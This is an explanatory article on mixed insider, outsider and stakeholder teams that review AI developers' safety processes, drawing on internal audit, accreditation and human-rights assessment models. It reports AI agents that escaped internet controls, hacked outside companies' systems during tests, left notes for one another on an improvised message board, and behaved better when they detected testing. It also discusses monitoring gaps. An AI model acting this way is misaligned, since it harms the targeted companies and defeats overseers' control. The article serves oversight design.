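# Mixed internal and external review teams auditing the safety processes of AI developers

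## Safety processes at AI developers and who checks them

In a mixed review team, employees of an AI developer and people from outside the company jointly examine how the developer manages safety. Some teams also include stakeholders, the people or bodies that the developer's decisions affect. The team looks mainly at the organisation: who tests a new system, who decides whether it is safe enough to use, what staff record, and how they respond when something goes wrong. These repeatable ways of finding, judging, reducing and recording risk are the developer's safety processes, which include who has authority over decisions as well as the technical work.

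Many large developers set out part of their processes in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. All twelve promised some form of internal or external oversight, and eight set conditions under which they would stop developing a model. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on these documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance.

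### One model from training to release

The first safety process for a new model is setting risk thresholds. Before training, the developer writes down which capabilities would oblige it to change course. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI uses two levels, which METR reproduces. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them while it is still in development.

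Capability tests then show whether Larch has reached a threshold. Testers give the model questions and tasks during training and again before release. They have to draw out its best performance, which specialists call elicitation, because weak testing can make a dangerous model look harmless. In a 2024 review of the first year under its policy, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026).

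Suppose that Larch crosses the threshold for biological weapons. The developer adds safeguards: filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for vetted scientists, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). It must also check whether the safeguards hold. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, divides the typical internal assessment into two stages. The first covers the model's capability, and the second covers how effective the safeguards are and what risk remains.

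Larch will probably write code and run experiments inside the company before any customer sees it, often with fewer restrictions than the public version will have. Its internal use therefore needs monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review before internal deployment, automated monitoring of what models do inside the company, and sandboxing, which confines a model to an isolated computer environment.

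At Anthropic, internal experts draft a periodic risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether to approve the assessment and any deployment plans that follow from it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, learn of the decision afterwards. Their explicit approval is needed only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to risks that other developers already create.

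Incident handling can begin at any of these points. For example, during a test of Larch's hacking skills, a monitoring tool might report that copies of the model are leaving notes for one another on a shared server. An engineer on call then has to judge whether this is odd but harmless, or a breach. The developer should have decided beforehand whom she tells, whether she may stop the test herself, and who may restart it.

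An employee may also think that her superiors are ignoring a safety problem, so a developer needs a channel for staff concerns. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of possible breaches of its policy, offers more than one recipient, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and updates its board quarterly. Staff still have to believe that using such channels is safe. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive company information, and two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account. One of the two also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

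### The events of 2026

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability at OpenAI, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision) got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the models were its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI later admitted that staff had seen early signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and also saw forbidden internet access, yet the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp that the board existed or why it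 mattered. On 27 June a monitoring tool also raised an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, investigated the breach. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the May and June warnings.

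In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three companies, and in September the company disclosed a further instance, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to improve their models more slowly. LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) quotes his immediate commitment to give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access to our systems". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered that "we will do the same". Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei and suggested that companies review one another's models, without explicitly committing his own company to the plan.

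Outside reviewers who work inside a developer are called embedded evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that a conventional outside tester receives a model shortly before release and reports how it performed, while an embedded evaluator could follow the model's development and examine the decisions behind its behaviour. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator within days, and before the end of September six developers had signed a voluntary White House document that included work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The pledges also had commercial uses. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap, in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, that investors were being asked to pay for its credibility on safety. Amodei has since written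 a second essay calling for legislation that would include embedded evaluators and mandatory risk assessments, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

### Testing the model and reviewing the process

A test result for Larch applies to one version of the model under stated conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that it is very difficult to make such results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. Test results remain among the best evidence of a model's safety, but a developer that relies on them needs a way to handle misleading results.

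Reviewers of the process therefore also examine the tests. They ask whether the testers had enough time, whether they tested the version that the company released, and whether a worrying result reached someone with the power to delay the release, and what that person did. The OpenAI case shows why these questions need separate answers. Staff had already seen the relevant behaviour in May, but the company lacked a reliable way to act on what they saw. OpenAI's remedies include clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A reviewer can check such a rule by comparing the time of each past alert with the time somebody paused the run.

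*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four types of information that reviewers can use as evidence: structural, procedural, operational and technical. At Larch's developer, an organisation chart would show who has the authority to stop a test, and internal reports would show how the company means to use that authority. Interviews would show whether the engineer on call has heard of the rule, and the monitoring system's records would show whether anyone has applied it. Reviewers who read only the documents would learn how the process is meant to work, but not whether staff follow it.

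None of this measures how dangerous Larch is, since a model from a careless developer may be harmless, and even a conscientious developer may release a dangerous one because nobody yet knows how to test for the relevant behaviour. An advantage of a process review is that its findings can also be relevant to the next model if the developer keeps the same process.

### Compliance and adequacy

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. A compliance review checks whether a developer follows its safety framework, while an adequacy review checks whether the framework and the way the developer carries it out are enough to control the risk.

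Larch's developer could pass the first and fail the second. Suppose its framework requires automated monitoring of every customer's use of the model but has no rule about tests inside the company. The developer installs the monitors, keeps complete records and answers every alert on time. A compliance reviewer samples the records and finds no fault. But copies of Larch in an internal hacking test find a way onto the internet, and nobody is watching because the framework doesn't require monitoring of internal tests. OpenAI had a comparable gap in July, when it monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the evaluations that led to the breach. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, though it made that judgement with hindsight.

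The opposite result is also possible. Anthropic reported in its 2024 self-review that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the deadline in its own policy. It said the extra time had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. A compliance reviewer would have to record the missed deadline. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether six months is short enough, and the 2024 self-review contained only the company's own opinion on that.

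How much a clean compliance result means depends on how demanding the framework is. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes early commitments as often vague and thinly justified, and defends this as a trade-off for moving fast. He would rather critics looked at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and resolve the open questions. That is a fair defence of publishing early, but a company can hardly break a vague promise, so complying with one shows less. Frequent revision also makes compliance harder to review. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, so a reviewer has to establish which text applied on which day.

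The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current version sets out the company's own plans alongside recommendations for what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It could therefore keep every promise it has made while the risk stayed higher than it thinks acceptable. The critic Nathan Calvin, whose objections are listed in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also complains that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, a reviewer who checked the company's internal use of its models against that document alone could never find a breach.

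Anthropic has arranged for both kinds of outside review. Roughly once a year, it commissions a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. Anthropic says this review does not concern "substantive outcomes". Separate external reviewers are to judge the reasoning in its risk reports and say where they disagree. This second review comes much closer to assessing adequacy, but it is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a report covers models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and its public version omits information important to judging the risk.

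### First-, second- and third-party review

Auditors in many industries classify a review by the reviewer's relation to the organisation. In a first-party review, such as Anthropic's 2024 exercise, the organisation examines itself, using its own staff or people acting on its behalf. In a second-party review, the reviewer has a direct interest in the organisation and is usually a customer. For example, a bank that plans to build its services on Larch might send its own specialists to inspect the developer's incident records before signing. In a third-party review, the reviewer is separate from both the organisation and its customers. Musk's suggestion doesn't fit exactly into any of these categories, but a rival has a stake in the outcome, so it is closer to a second party than to a third.

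Homewood and colleagues list accounting firms, specialist evaluators, security auditors and law firms among the possible third-party reviewers, and suggest that an accounting firm and an evaluation firm could work together. They expect the public to trust outside findings more than a company's account of itself. They also cite research from other fields in which employees told auditors about problems they had kept from senior management. The drawbacks they identify are the cost, the risk that secrets leak, and the possibility that an inaccurate review creates a false sense of security. They use the word "review" because "audit" tends to imply a more formal procedure and greater assurance.

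The kind of review depends on more than who employs the reviewer. The Frontier Model Forum describes some outside assessors who confirm a developer's results or test its claims with their own methods, and others who add expertise or staff to the developer's internal assessment. A biologist who designs Larch's weapons tests under the direction of the developer's safety team is doing first-party work, even if a university pays her salary. If she later joins a review of how the company ran those tests, she will be examining her own work. The same difficulty arises for every member of a mixed team, so readers learn little from the label "third-party" unless they know who directed the work and who had the final say on the findings.

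## Insiders, outsiders and stakeholders on one team

The insiders on a mixed review team are people whom the reviewed developer employs or otherwise directs. An outsider works for somebody else but may still not be independent, for example because she owns shares in the developer or hopes for a job there. Mixed teams can divide the work in very different ways, so readers of a review need to know who gathered the evidence, who judged it and who signed the findings. The table gives five possible arrangements.

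| Arrangement | Who gathers evidence | Who judges it | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint team | Insiders and outsiders together | The whole team | Everyone |
| Outsider-led team | Outsiders, with insiders as guides | Outsiders | Outsiders |
| Self-assessment with independent validation | Insiders; outsiders repeat a sample | Insiders, then outsiders | Both, with any dissent stated |
| Insider report with a separate outside review | Mainly insiders | Each side separately | Each side signs its own document |
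| Embedded evaluator | An outsider working inside the developer | The outsider | Depends on the contract |

A joint team is closest to the ordinary meaning of the term. Two engineers from the developer of Larch (the imaginary model from the example above) and three people from an evaluation firm would read the incident records together, argue about them and publish one report under all five names.

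In an outsider-led team, the insiders explain what the outsiders find but have no vote on what it means. *Methodology for assessment of public health emergency preparedness and response synergies* describes a study that worked roughly this way. The study team drafted reports on several countries, asked national contacts to check them, and concluded that it had made no fundamental errors of interpretation, "at least according to" the contacts who read the drafts. The qualification matters because a contact who can correct a misunderstanding can also object to an accurate but unwelcome finding.

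Anthropic's plan for outside reviewers to comment on its risk reports keeps the insider report and the outside review separate, rather than putting insiders and outsiders on one team. Readers can see where the two sides disagree, but the outsiders start from a text in which insiders have already decided what is worth discussing.

An embedded evaluator who works alone isn't a mixed team, but she becomes part of one if the developer's staff join her review. Nigam, Sackett and Golden (2022), in *Duality and Social Position*, studied people who were part outsider and part insider in a peer coaching programme in Canadian hospitals. Earlier research had shown that such people can be important in changing an organisation. An evaluator with that kind of influence should not help design safeguards she may later review.

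### Self-assessment with independent validation

The most detailed model for sharing a review between insiders and outsiders comes from internal auditing. Internal auditors are employees who examine their own organisation's controls and risk management and report to its board. Their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors, requires an outside assessment of each internal audit department at least every five years. A department can also meet this requirement by assessing itself and having an outsider validate the result.

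The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Self-Assessment with Independent Validation*, a manual chapter written for the standards in force before 2024, explains the procedure. The head of internal audit supervises a team of her own staff, who do the same basic work as a full outside team, decide whether the department conforms to the standards, and draft a report. They send their documents to the independent validator well before the visit.

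The validator then repeats a sample of the tests and may open audit files that the internal team did not select. She interviews at least the chair of the board committee that oversees internal audit, the chief executive, the manager the department reports to, and the partner at the firm that audits the company's accounts. The two sides agree on who should receive a survey and the department sends it, but the replies normally go directly to the validator. If she disagrees with the self-assessment, she can add text specifying the points in dispute. Both sides sign the final report. In the version that the Institute of Internal Auditors sells as a service, described in its *Quality Assessments Self-assessment with Independent Validation*, the validator either signs the department's report or issues a separate one about the discrepancies.

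Under the older chapter, the head of internal audit sends the report to senior management and the board. In the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the board should instead receive the complete results directly from the assessor, which makes it harder for anyone to soften bad news before it reaches the board. The board should also approve the reason for choosing a self-assessment over a full external assessment.

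A validator costs less than a full outside team because they spend much less time on site, but the department's own staff may have to do more work. The Institute of Internal Auditors acknowledges that a full external assessment may be broader and perhaps more robust. According to *Quality Pre Assessment* (2026), departments that chose a self-assessment also cannot get the quality certificate that the institute gives to departments with the highest rating.

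The same procedure could work at Larch's developer. Suppose its safety staff review 100 monitoring alerts and conclude that colleagues handled all of them correctly, when in fact they mishandled five. A validator who rechecks ten alerts at random has a 58 percent chance of missing all five. If she rechecks thirty, the chance falls to 16 percent. She can do better by choosing alerts deliberately. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), assessors who repeat a developer's model tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

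However, a sample of alerts cannot include events that the monitors missed. A validator who rechecked only the alerts from OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning would have found none from the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach. She would also need to find out which activities produced no records, and interviews are probably the best way to do that.

### People who are hard to classify

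An engineer who left the developer six months ago is an outsider by employment, but she may have written some of the rules under review or still have close friends on the safety team. The Institute of Internal Auditors does not automatically exclude former employees, but considers how long they have been independent. A related rule gives some idea of a suitable interval. If the head of internal audit temporarily runs another part of the business, an independent third party must provide assurance for that part until 12 months after that role ends. By that measure, six months is too short for the engineer to judge her former team, though she would still be very useful to interview. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the most advanced AI developers, recommends cooling-off periods in both directions, which would also restrict an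 auditor who plans to join the developer.

Whether a paid contractor, such as the biologist who designs Larch's weapons tests, counts as an insider or an outsider depends mainly on who directs her work. Payment alone does not settle this, since developers also pay outside reviewers. A consulting firm could even advise a developer and review it in the same year, and the advice may then compromise the review.

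An employee of a rival developer is an outsider with a conflict of interest. The institute does not regard two organisations that assess each other as independent, but it may accept a rotation among three or more. Musk's suggestion that AI companies review one another could take that form. The comparison with internal audit departments is imperfect, because they do not usually compete with one another for customers, while AI developers do. A rival's employee might be too harsh or too lenient, and would see information that her employer could use.

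A non-executive director sits on the developer's board without having a management job. She helps to direct the developer rather than working under its direction, so she fits neither definition neatly. A review should count her as an insider, because the board's oversight is part of what the reviewers should examine. The institute likewise does not treat people from a body that regularly oversees an organisation as independent assessors of it. By the same reasoning, the trustees who elect some of Anthropic's directors could not serve as outside reviewers of Anthropic. Directors and trustees are better placed to receive the findings and demand a response.

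An evaluator may have a desk at the developer and a company laptop and still be an outsider, as long as somebody other than the developer directs her work. If the head of safety starts giving her tasks, she can gradually become an insider in effect, even though her contract has not changed. Mercer (2007) studied staff appraisal at two Middle Eastern universities while lecturing at both, and described having varying degrees of insider status at the two, which affected decisions about how much to tell colleagues about the research. The evaluator's own employer may also put pressure on her. In *Selecting an External Quality Assessment (EQA) Assessor* (2025), IIA-Australia expects an assessor to give her own opinion, regardless of her firm's commercial interests.

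### The argument for mixing

The case for a mixed team has three premises: insiders know where to look, outsiders can say things that insiders cannot, and a developer is more likely to act on findings that both groups endorse. If all three are true, a mixed team should find more problems and get more of them fixed than a team of only insiders or only outsiders.

There is good reason to think that insiders know where to look. In *Alternative Perspectives in the Organizational Sciences*, Evered and Louis (1981) distinguished involved researchers, who try to understand a particular situation from within an organisation, from detached researchers, who bring their categories with them. Someone who arrives at Larch's developer with a checklist may never ask about a risk that the checklist omits. In *Implementation and use of electronic synoptic cancer reporting*, a study of six Norwegian pathology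 laboratories, the researchers considered personal experience of such reporting necessary to design the study properly, to be accepted by interviewees and to understand their answers.

But insiders see an organisation from their own position in it. The same researchers later thought that they should have interviewed more pathologists outside departmental leadership. If a review team's insider had been one of the OpenAI leaders who had not grasped that the agents' message board existed, the team might still have missed it. The insider should therefore be somebody close to the work. Outsiders could instead interview insiders and read their records, as Brundage and colleagues propose, without giving them a seat on the team. This is a serious objection to including insiders, but an interviewer who has never heard of a message board is unlikely to ask about it.

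The second premise is that outsiders can speak more freely. They have no manager at the developer who could hold back a promotion, and staff may be franker with them. *Lessons from insiders*, on research with victims of crime, notes that some people would rather discuss personal matters with a "professional stranger" than with someone from their social circle. A mixed team can lose this advantage if it brings one of the interviewee's colleagues to the interview. Outsiders may also have reasons to keep quiet, such as the hope of another contract.

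In *The homecomer and the stranger* (2014), Bröckerhoff shows that having an insider as interviewer can help or hinder an interview. She studied drug policy in Kazakhstan with Eva Kipnis, who grew up there. The newly arrived director of an international organisation seemed hesitant to talk about the country in front of a Kazakhstani, so Bröckerhoff led that interview. A heroin user was hostile to both researchers at first, but agreed to take part because she trusted Kipnis. A review team could therefore let each employee choose whether to speak to an insider, an outsider or both.

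Evidence for the third premise, that shared findings lead to action, is weaker. In *An Imprinting Organization Development Experience*, Bartunek recalls a school principal who was interested in having her study a programme of change, partly because the principal was sure it would succeed. When it did not succeed in the original period, the principal did not want Bartunek to write about it. This was one of the experiences that led Bartunek to analyse and write about such projects with people inside the organisation, and she reports that in some cases the insiders began to act differently as a result. But a sceptic could argue that a principal who shared authorship would have had even more power to keep the failure out of print.

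*Mirror, Mirror Outside My Wall* (McKenzie and Bartunek, 2023) describes a collaboration of about ten years between an outside professor and the head of a British university research centre. McKenzie and Bartunek credit the collaboration with changes in the centre's practice, and argue that a safe, long-term relationship allowed the insider to question her own assumptions. However, their evidence is largely the insider's own account of important moments, and the outsider already admired the centre when they began. The insider was also responsible for keeping the centre solvent. The case makes it plausible that insiders learn from such work, but it offers little evidence on whether an AI company would fix a dangerous fault that its managers would rather ignore. Authority may work better than shared ownership. The Institute of Internal Auditors, for example, relies on the board to approve a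 plan for correcting deficiencies, set a timetable and monitor progress.

### Keeping each other honest

Bartunek and Meryl Reis Louis developed a method for such collaborations in their 1996 book *Insider/Outsider Team Research*, and Bröckerhoff describes how she and Kipnis applied it. Both helped design the research and took part in the interviews. They avoided exchanging opinions about the setting before each interview and wrote down their impressions afterwards, with Bröckerhoff often going first so that Kipnis's reading would not influence hers. They agreed to analyse the material independently, met regularly to compare interpretations, and had equal authority over the findings. A third researcher who had not been in Kazakhstan joined the analysis.

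Bröckerhoff and Kipnis's notes sometimes differed sharply. In one interview, officials asked Kipnis many questions about her upbringing, family and friends. Bröckerhoff took this as small talk, but Kipnis took it as a veiled threat meant to make the researchers follow the officials' confidentiality rules. If they had settled on one interpretation during the interview, the other might never have reached the analysis.

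The method could help a safety review. Suppose an engineer waited two hours before responding to an alert about Larch. The insider on the team writes that this was normal because the monitor often raises false alarms, while the outsider writes that nobody should wait two hours. When they compare notes, they may realise that both observations matter, and that frequent false alarms have taught staff to ignore the monitor. If they had discussed the alert first, the outsider might have accepted the insider's explanation.

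Equal authority is harder to carry over. Kipnis knew the country well, but the study did not judge her employer, whereas an employee of Larch's developer would be helping to decide whether her own company had failed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be independent and to set their own criteria. They would let the company correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions. Their proposal fits an outsider-led team much better than a joint one. A reasonable compromise would be for insiders to help find and interpret the evidence and for outsiders to make the final judgement. If insiders also take part in that judgement, the outsiders need at least the right to publish a dissent.

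### Seats for stakeholders

Stakeholders can represent the people whom Larch's failure would hurt most, who may not be the insiders and outside experts who know it well. Stakeholders might include staff representatives, a hospital that uses Larch, residents near a data centre, or a public body responsible for emergencies. If the developer's agents had broken into a company's systems, as happened to Hugging Face, that company would have an obvious claim to a place on the team. Staff representatives are insiders as well as stakeholders, but they speak for their colleagues, so management should not choose them. The expert panel that reviewed Boeing's safety processes included people from trade unions.

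If the developer chooses the other stakeholders, it can choose friendly ones. The American Evaluation Association's *Guiding Principles For Evaluators*, last updated in 2025, ask evaluators to include all perspectives, particularly those that are "typically excluded or oppositional". They also require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest before accepting a commission. One way to include all perspectives would be to let staff elect their representative and let customers' associations and civil society groups nominate theirs. This works less well for a risk such as a biological weapon, which could affect almost anyone. An election among all the possible victims is impossible, so a public body may be the closest thing to a representative.

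It also matters what stakeholders are there to decide. The American Evaluation Association asks evaluators to consult affected people about the main questions, the methods, independent sources of knowledge and the use of the results. Most of this concerns the scope of a review, though the association also wants them involved in interpreting the findings. There is a good argument for giving stakeholders particular influence over how much risk is tolerable. Suppose reviewers estimate that Larch's monitors miss one attempted breach in twenty. Checking that estimate is a technical matter, but expertise in monitoring gives a reviewer no special authority on whether one in twenty is acceptable, which depends on what people are willing to risk and for what benefit.

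The two questions are hard to separate in practice. The reviewers may be able to say only that the monitors miss between one attempt in fifty and one in ten. Someone then has to decide how cautious to be about that range, and the people who would be harmed have good reason to want a say in the decision.

Stakeholders can contribute sensibly only if they know the relevant facts. Another of Bartunek's stories is about a school where she taught, in which outside consultants were encouraging teachers to make decisions by consensus. The principal threatened to dismiss a teacher for improper behaviour with female students, but the teacher and two friends resigned first, blaming a lack of collaboration. The consultants had the staff spend a whole day considering whether to invite the three back, although only the principal knew what had happened. Stakeholders who judge a safety process without seeing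 the incident records would be in a similar position to those teachers. If the developer cannot show them the records, it would be more honest to limit their role to questions about the scope of the review and the level of tolerable risk.

### How the Global Network Initiative assesses technology companies

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) gives stakeholders much more power than that. Its members are companies, civil society organisations, investors and academics who want to protect freedom of expression and privacy when governments demand user data, the removal of content or restrictions on communication. GNI examines company processes, though not for AI safety. *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* (Aung, 2025) reports that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo went through the first assessment cycle in 2013 and 2014, and that the number of companies had grown to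 eleven by the fourth.

The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) describes the current system, in which a company assesses itself after one year of membership and presents the result to GNI's board for information only. Independent assessors then examine the company every two to three years. They carry out a process review of its systems, policies and procedures, and use case studies to see how these worked in practice. An assessment typically includes eight case studies, and the toolkit suggests that four concern specific government demands, divided between freedom of expression and privacy.

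The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has an Accountability Committee that accredits assessors, and each company picks one from the accredited pool and agrees on the cost and timetable. The company may draft most answers and case studies. The assessor must then verify these drafts and write certain sections herself, and she remains responsible for the whole report. Assessors also interview employees, according to GNI's *Foster Accountability*. Before the committee and the board see the report, the company may correct factual errors and suggest some revisions and redactions, according to GNI's *Assessment FAQ*.

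The assessor supplies the evidence, and GNI's Accountability Committee and board decide whether the company has met its obligations. They ask whether the company is making a good-faith effort to carry out GNI's principles and is improving over time. The board used to make this decision alone. As Aung explains, GNI had grown from 22 founding members to more than 100, and the board wanted to draw on more of their expertise. In the fifth cycle, which began in 2024, a task force from the committee makes an initial determination about each company and the board makes the final one. Any member that meets the requirements on participation, confidentiality and training can join the committee. GNI also staggered the assessments so that the reviews would no longer all arrive at once.

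This design is open to criticism. A company can choose a lenient assessor, and by writing the first draft it can influence what the assessor notices. GNI limits these risks by accrediting assessors, and if a participant or senior staff member raises a concern about an assessor's independence after the company has chosen one, GNI's board votes on it. The assessments also cover a limited period. For companies assessed in the second half of 2025, the reporting period began in October 2022, and assessors could use cases from the preceding year only by exception. Companies can also be members of the committee, so some of the people judging a company may work for other companies that GNI assesses.

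The results make it hard to judge how strict the system is. All five companies in the 2015/16 cycle were compliant, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Global Network Initiative Releases Public Report on the 2015/16 Independent Assessments*. The centre's *Tech telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI Principles* reports that in a later cycle covering eleven companies, the board made five recommendations to four of them. This may mean that GNI is lenient, or that companies willing to join already behave better than others. The assessment reports are confidential, so the public cannot check, but confidentiality lets civil society members see sensitive information that a company would probably not give to the public.

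An AI developer could divide the work the same way, with assessors gathering the evidence and a mixed board judging it. The board would need a stricter standard than good faith and improvement, because a developer can try hard, improve every year and still have safeguards that are too weak for its newest model.

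## How accreditation and programme review differ

In accreditation, an outside body uses visiting reviewers to decide whether an organisation, such as a university or hospital, meets published standards. In programme review, a university examines its own teaching with the help of colleagues from other departments, outside specialists and students, who recommend improvements. A mixed team at an AI developer could follow either model, and the choice affects how much the developer's staff risk by being honest.

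### Accreditation step by step

The *2023 Handbook of Accreditation* describes a typical procedure. Its publisher, the WASC Senior College and University Commission (WSCUC), is a Californian nonprofit that accredits colleges and universities. WSCUC has four published standards, which cover a college's mission and integrity, its teaching, its resources and organisation, and its efforts to improve. These are divided into 41 criteria. For example, a college must have an independent board that chooses and evaluates the chief executive. WSCUC tries to set out what colleges should achieve and lets them decide how to achieve it.

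The college begins with a self-study. Its staff fill in a worksheet that links every criterion to evidence, and write a report of up to 75 pages. The chief executive signs an attestation, a letter formally stating that the information the college has given its reviewers is accurate.

A team of peer reviewers, usually from similar institutions, then checks the evidence by reading the documents and later visiting the college. The team writes a report and makes a confidential recommendation, but WSCUC's commissioners make the decision. Before they do, the college can respond to the report in writing and send representatives to speak to them.

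WSCUC's commissioners can renew accreditation for six, eight or ten years. They can also issue a notice of concern to a college that meets the standards but seems likely to fall below them. A college that already falls short receives a warning, probation or an "order to show cause", which means it will lose its accreditation within a year unless it can demonstrate why it should not. The college must announce the sanction on its homepage. WSCUC may allow extra time for corrections, but when the extension ends it does not accept promises of future action as evidence. WSCUC publishes the team reports and its decision letters.

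Renewing accreditation takes about two years from the start of the self-study. One of the 41 criteria requires the college to review its degree programmes periodically, so accreditors also check whether it has a working system for doing so.

### Programme review step by step

The University of Edinburgh's *Internal Periodic Review Handbook* (2024) describes one such system. Scotland's public funder of universities requires a review of all teaching at least every six years. Edinburgh's review team consists of two members of university staff, two external members, a student and an administrator who drafts the report. The staff members and the student come from outside the School (a large department) under review. They don't need to know its subject, because at least one of the external members is an academic in that field.

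Other universities mix their teams differently. The usual team in the University of Chichester's *Periodic Review* (2022) includes someone from the department under review and a representative of employers. The University of Leicester's teams include an officer of the students' union and a lay member of the Council, the university's governing body.

At Edinburgh the head of the School nominates the two outsiders, and a senior university official approves them. The university normally rejects anyone who has worked or studied there in the past five years, or who has recently done significant joint research with staff closely involved in the programmes.

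About four months before the visit, the reviewers and the School agree on the scope. Part of it is standard across the university, and the School and its students propose the rest. The School then writes a confidential, self-critical report. Each reviewer reads it, studies a share of the supporting documents and suggests two questions for every meeting. During the visit, which normally lasts two days, the reviewers meet students without School staff present and do not attribute comments to individuals.

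Afterwards the School may correct factual errors in the draft, and the university publishes the final report. Reviewers must address each recommendation to a committee or post-holder with the power to act on it, rather than to "the University". Fourteen weeks after receiving the report, the School must explain what it will do about each recommendation and by when. It reports again after a year, and then annually until it has dealt with all of them.

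This procedure has a weakness near the end, when a university committee approves the report before publication and occasionally changes a recommendation to fit the university's priorities. That may be harmless if the recommendation concerns how quickly lecturers return essays, but a similar committee at an AI developer could soften a recommendation to delay a profitable model.

### What each process decides

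Accreditation decides an organisation's status, mainly for the benefit of people outside it. Students can find out whether a college is sound before they enrol, and public bodies can rely on the accreditor's judgement. Programme review mostly produces advice for the people who run the programme and their managers. Outsiders benefit less directly, for example when themes from Edinburgh's reviews feed into its annual report to the funder, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Internal Periodic Review University Standard Remit* (2025). The two can overlap, since a review under Heriot-Watt University's *Academic Review* also re-approves programmes for continued teaching.

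These purposes give the reviewed staff different reasons to be candid. Suppose a chemistry department has too few technicians to run its laboratories safely. Its head may be glad to tell the programme reviewers, because their report could persuade the university to hire more. Edinburgh presents its reviews as a way for Schools to be heard by management. The head of the university has less reason to mention the shortage to an accreditor who could put the university on probation.

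Similarly, the safety team at Larch's developer might welcome a finding that it has too few people to check alerts, while the chief executive might not want customers and regulators to read it. Reviewers may therefore hear more of the truth when their review has no consequences, but they have less power to make the company act.

### Do accredited hospitals have better results?

Accreditation is worth its cost only if the organisations that pass perform better, or if the process improves them. Hospitals are a good place to test this because they record deaths. American hospitals that want payment from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, can either submit to inspection by a state agency or pay a private organisation to accredit them. About three quarters pay for accreditation. The largest accreditor, The Joint Commission, has more than 80 percent of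 the market.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, BMJ, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected. The study analysed 4.2 million Medicare admissions from 2014, for 15 medical conditions and six kinds of surgery. It adjusted the results for differences between patients, such as age and existing illnesses, and between hospitals, such as size and location.

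| Result | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

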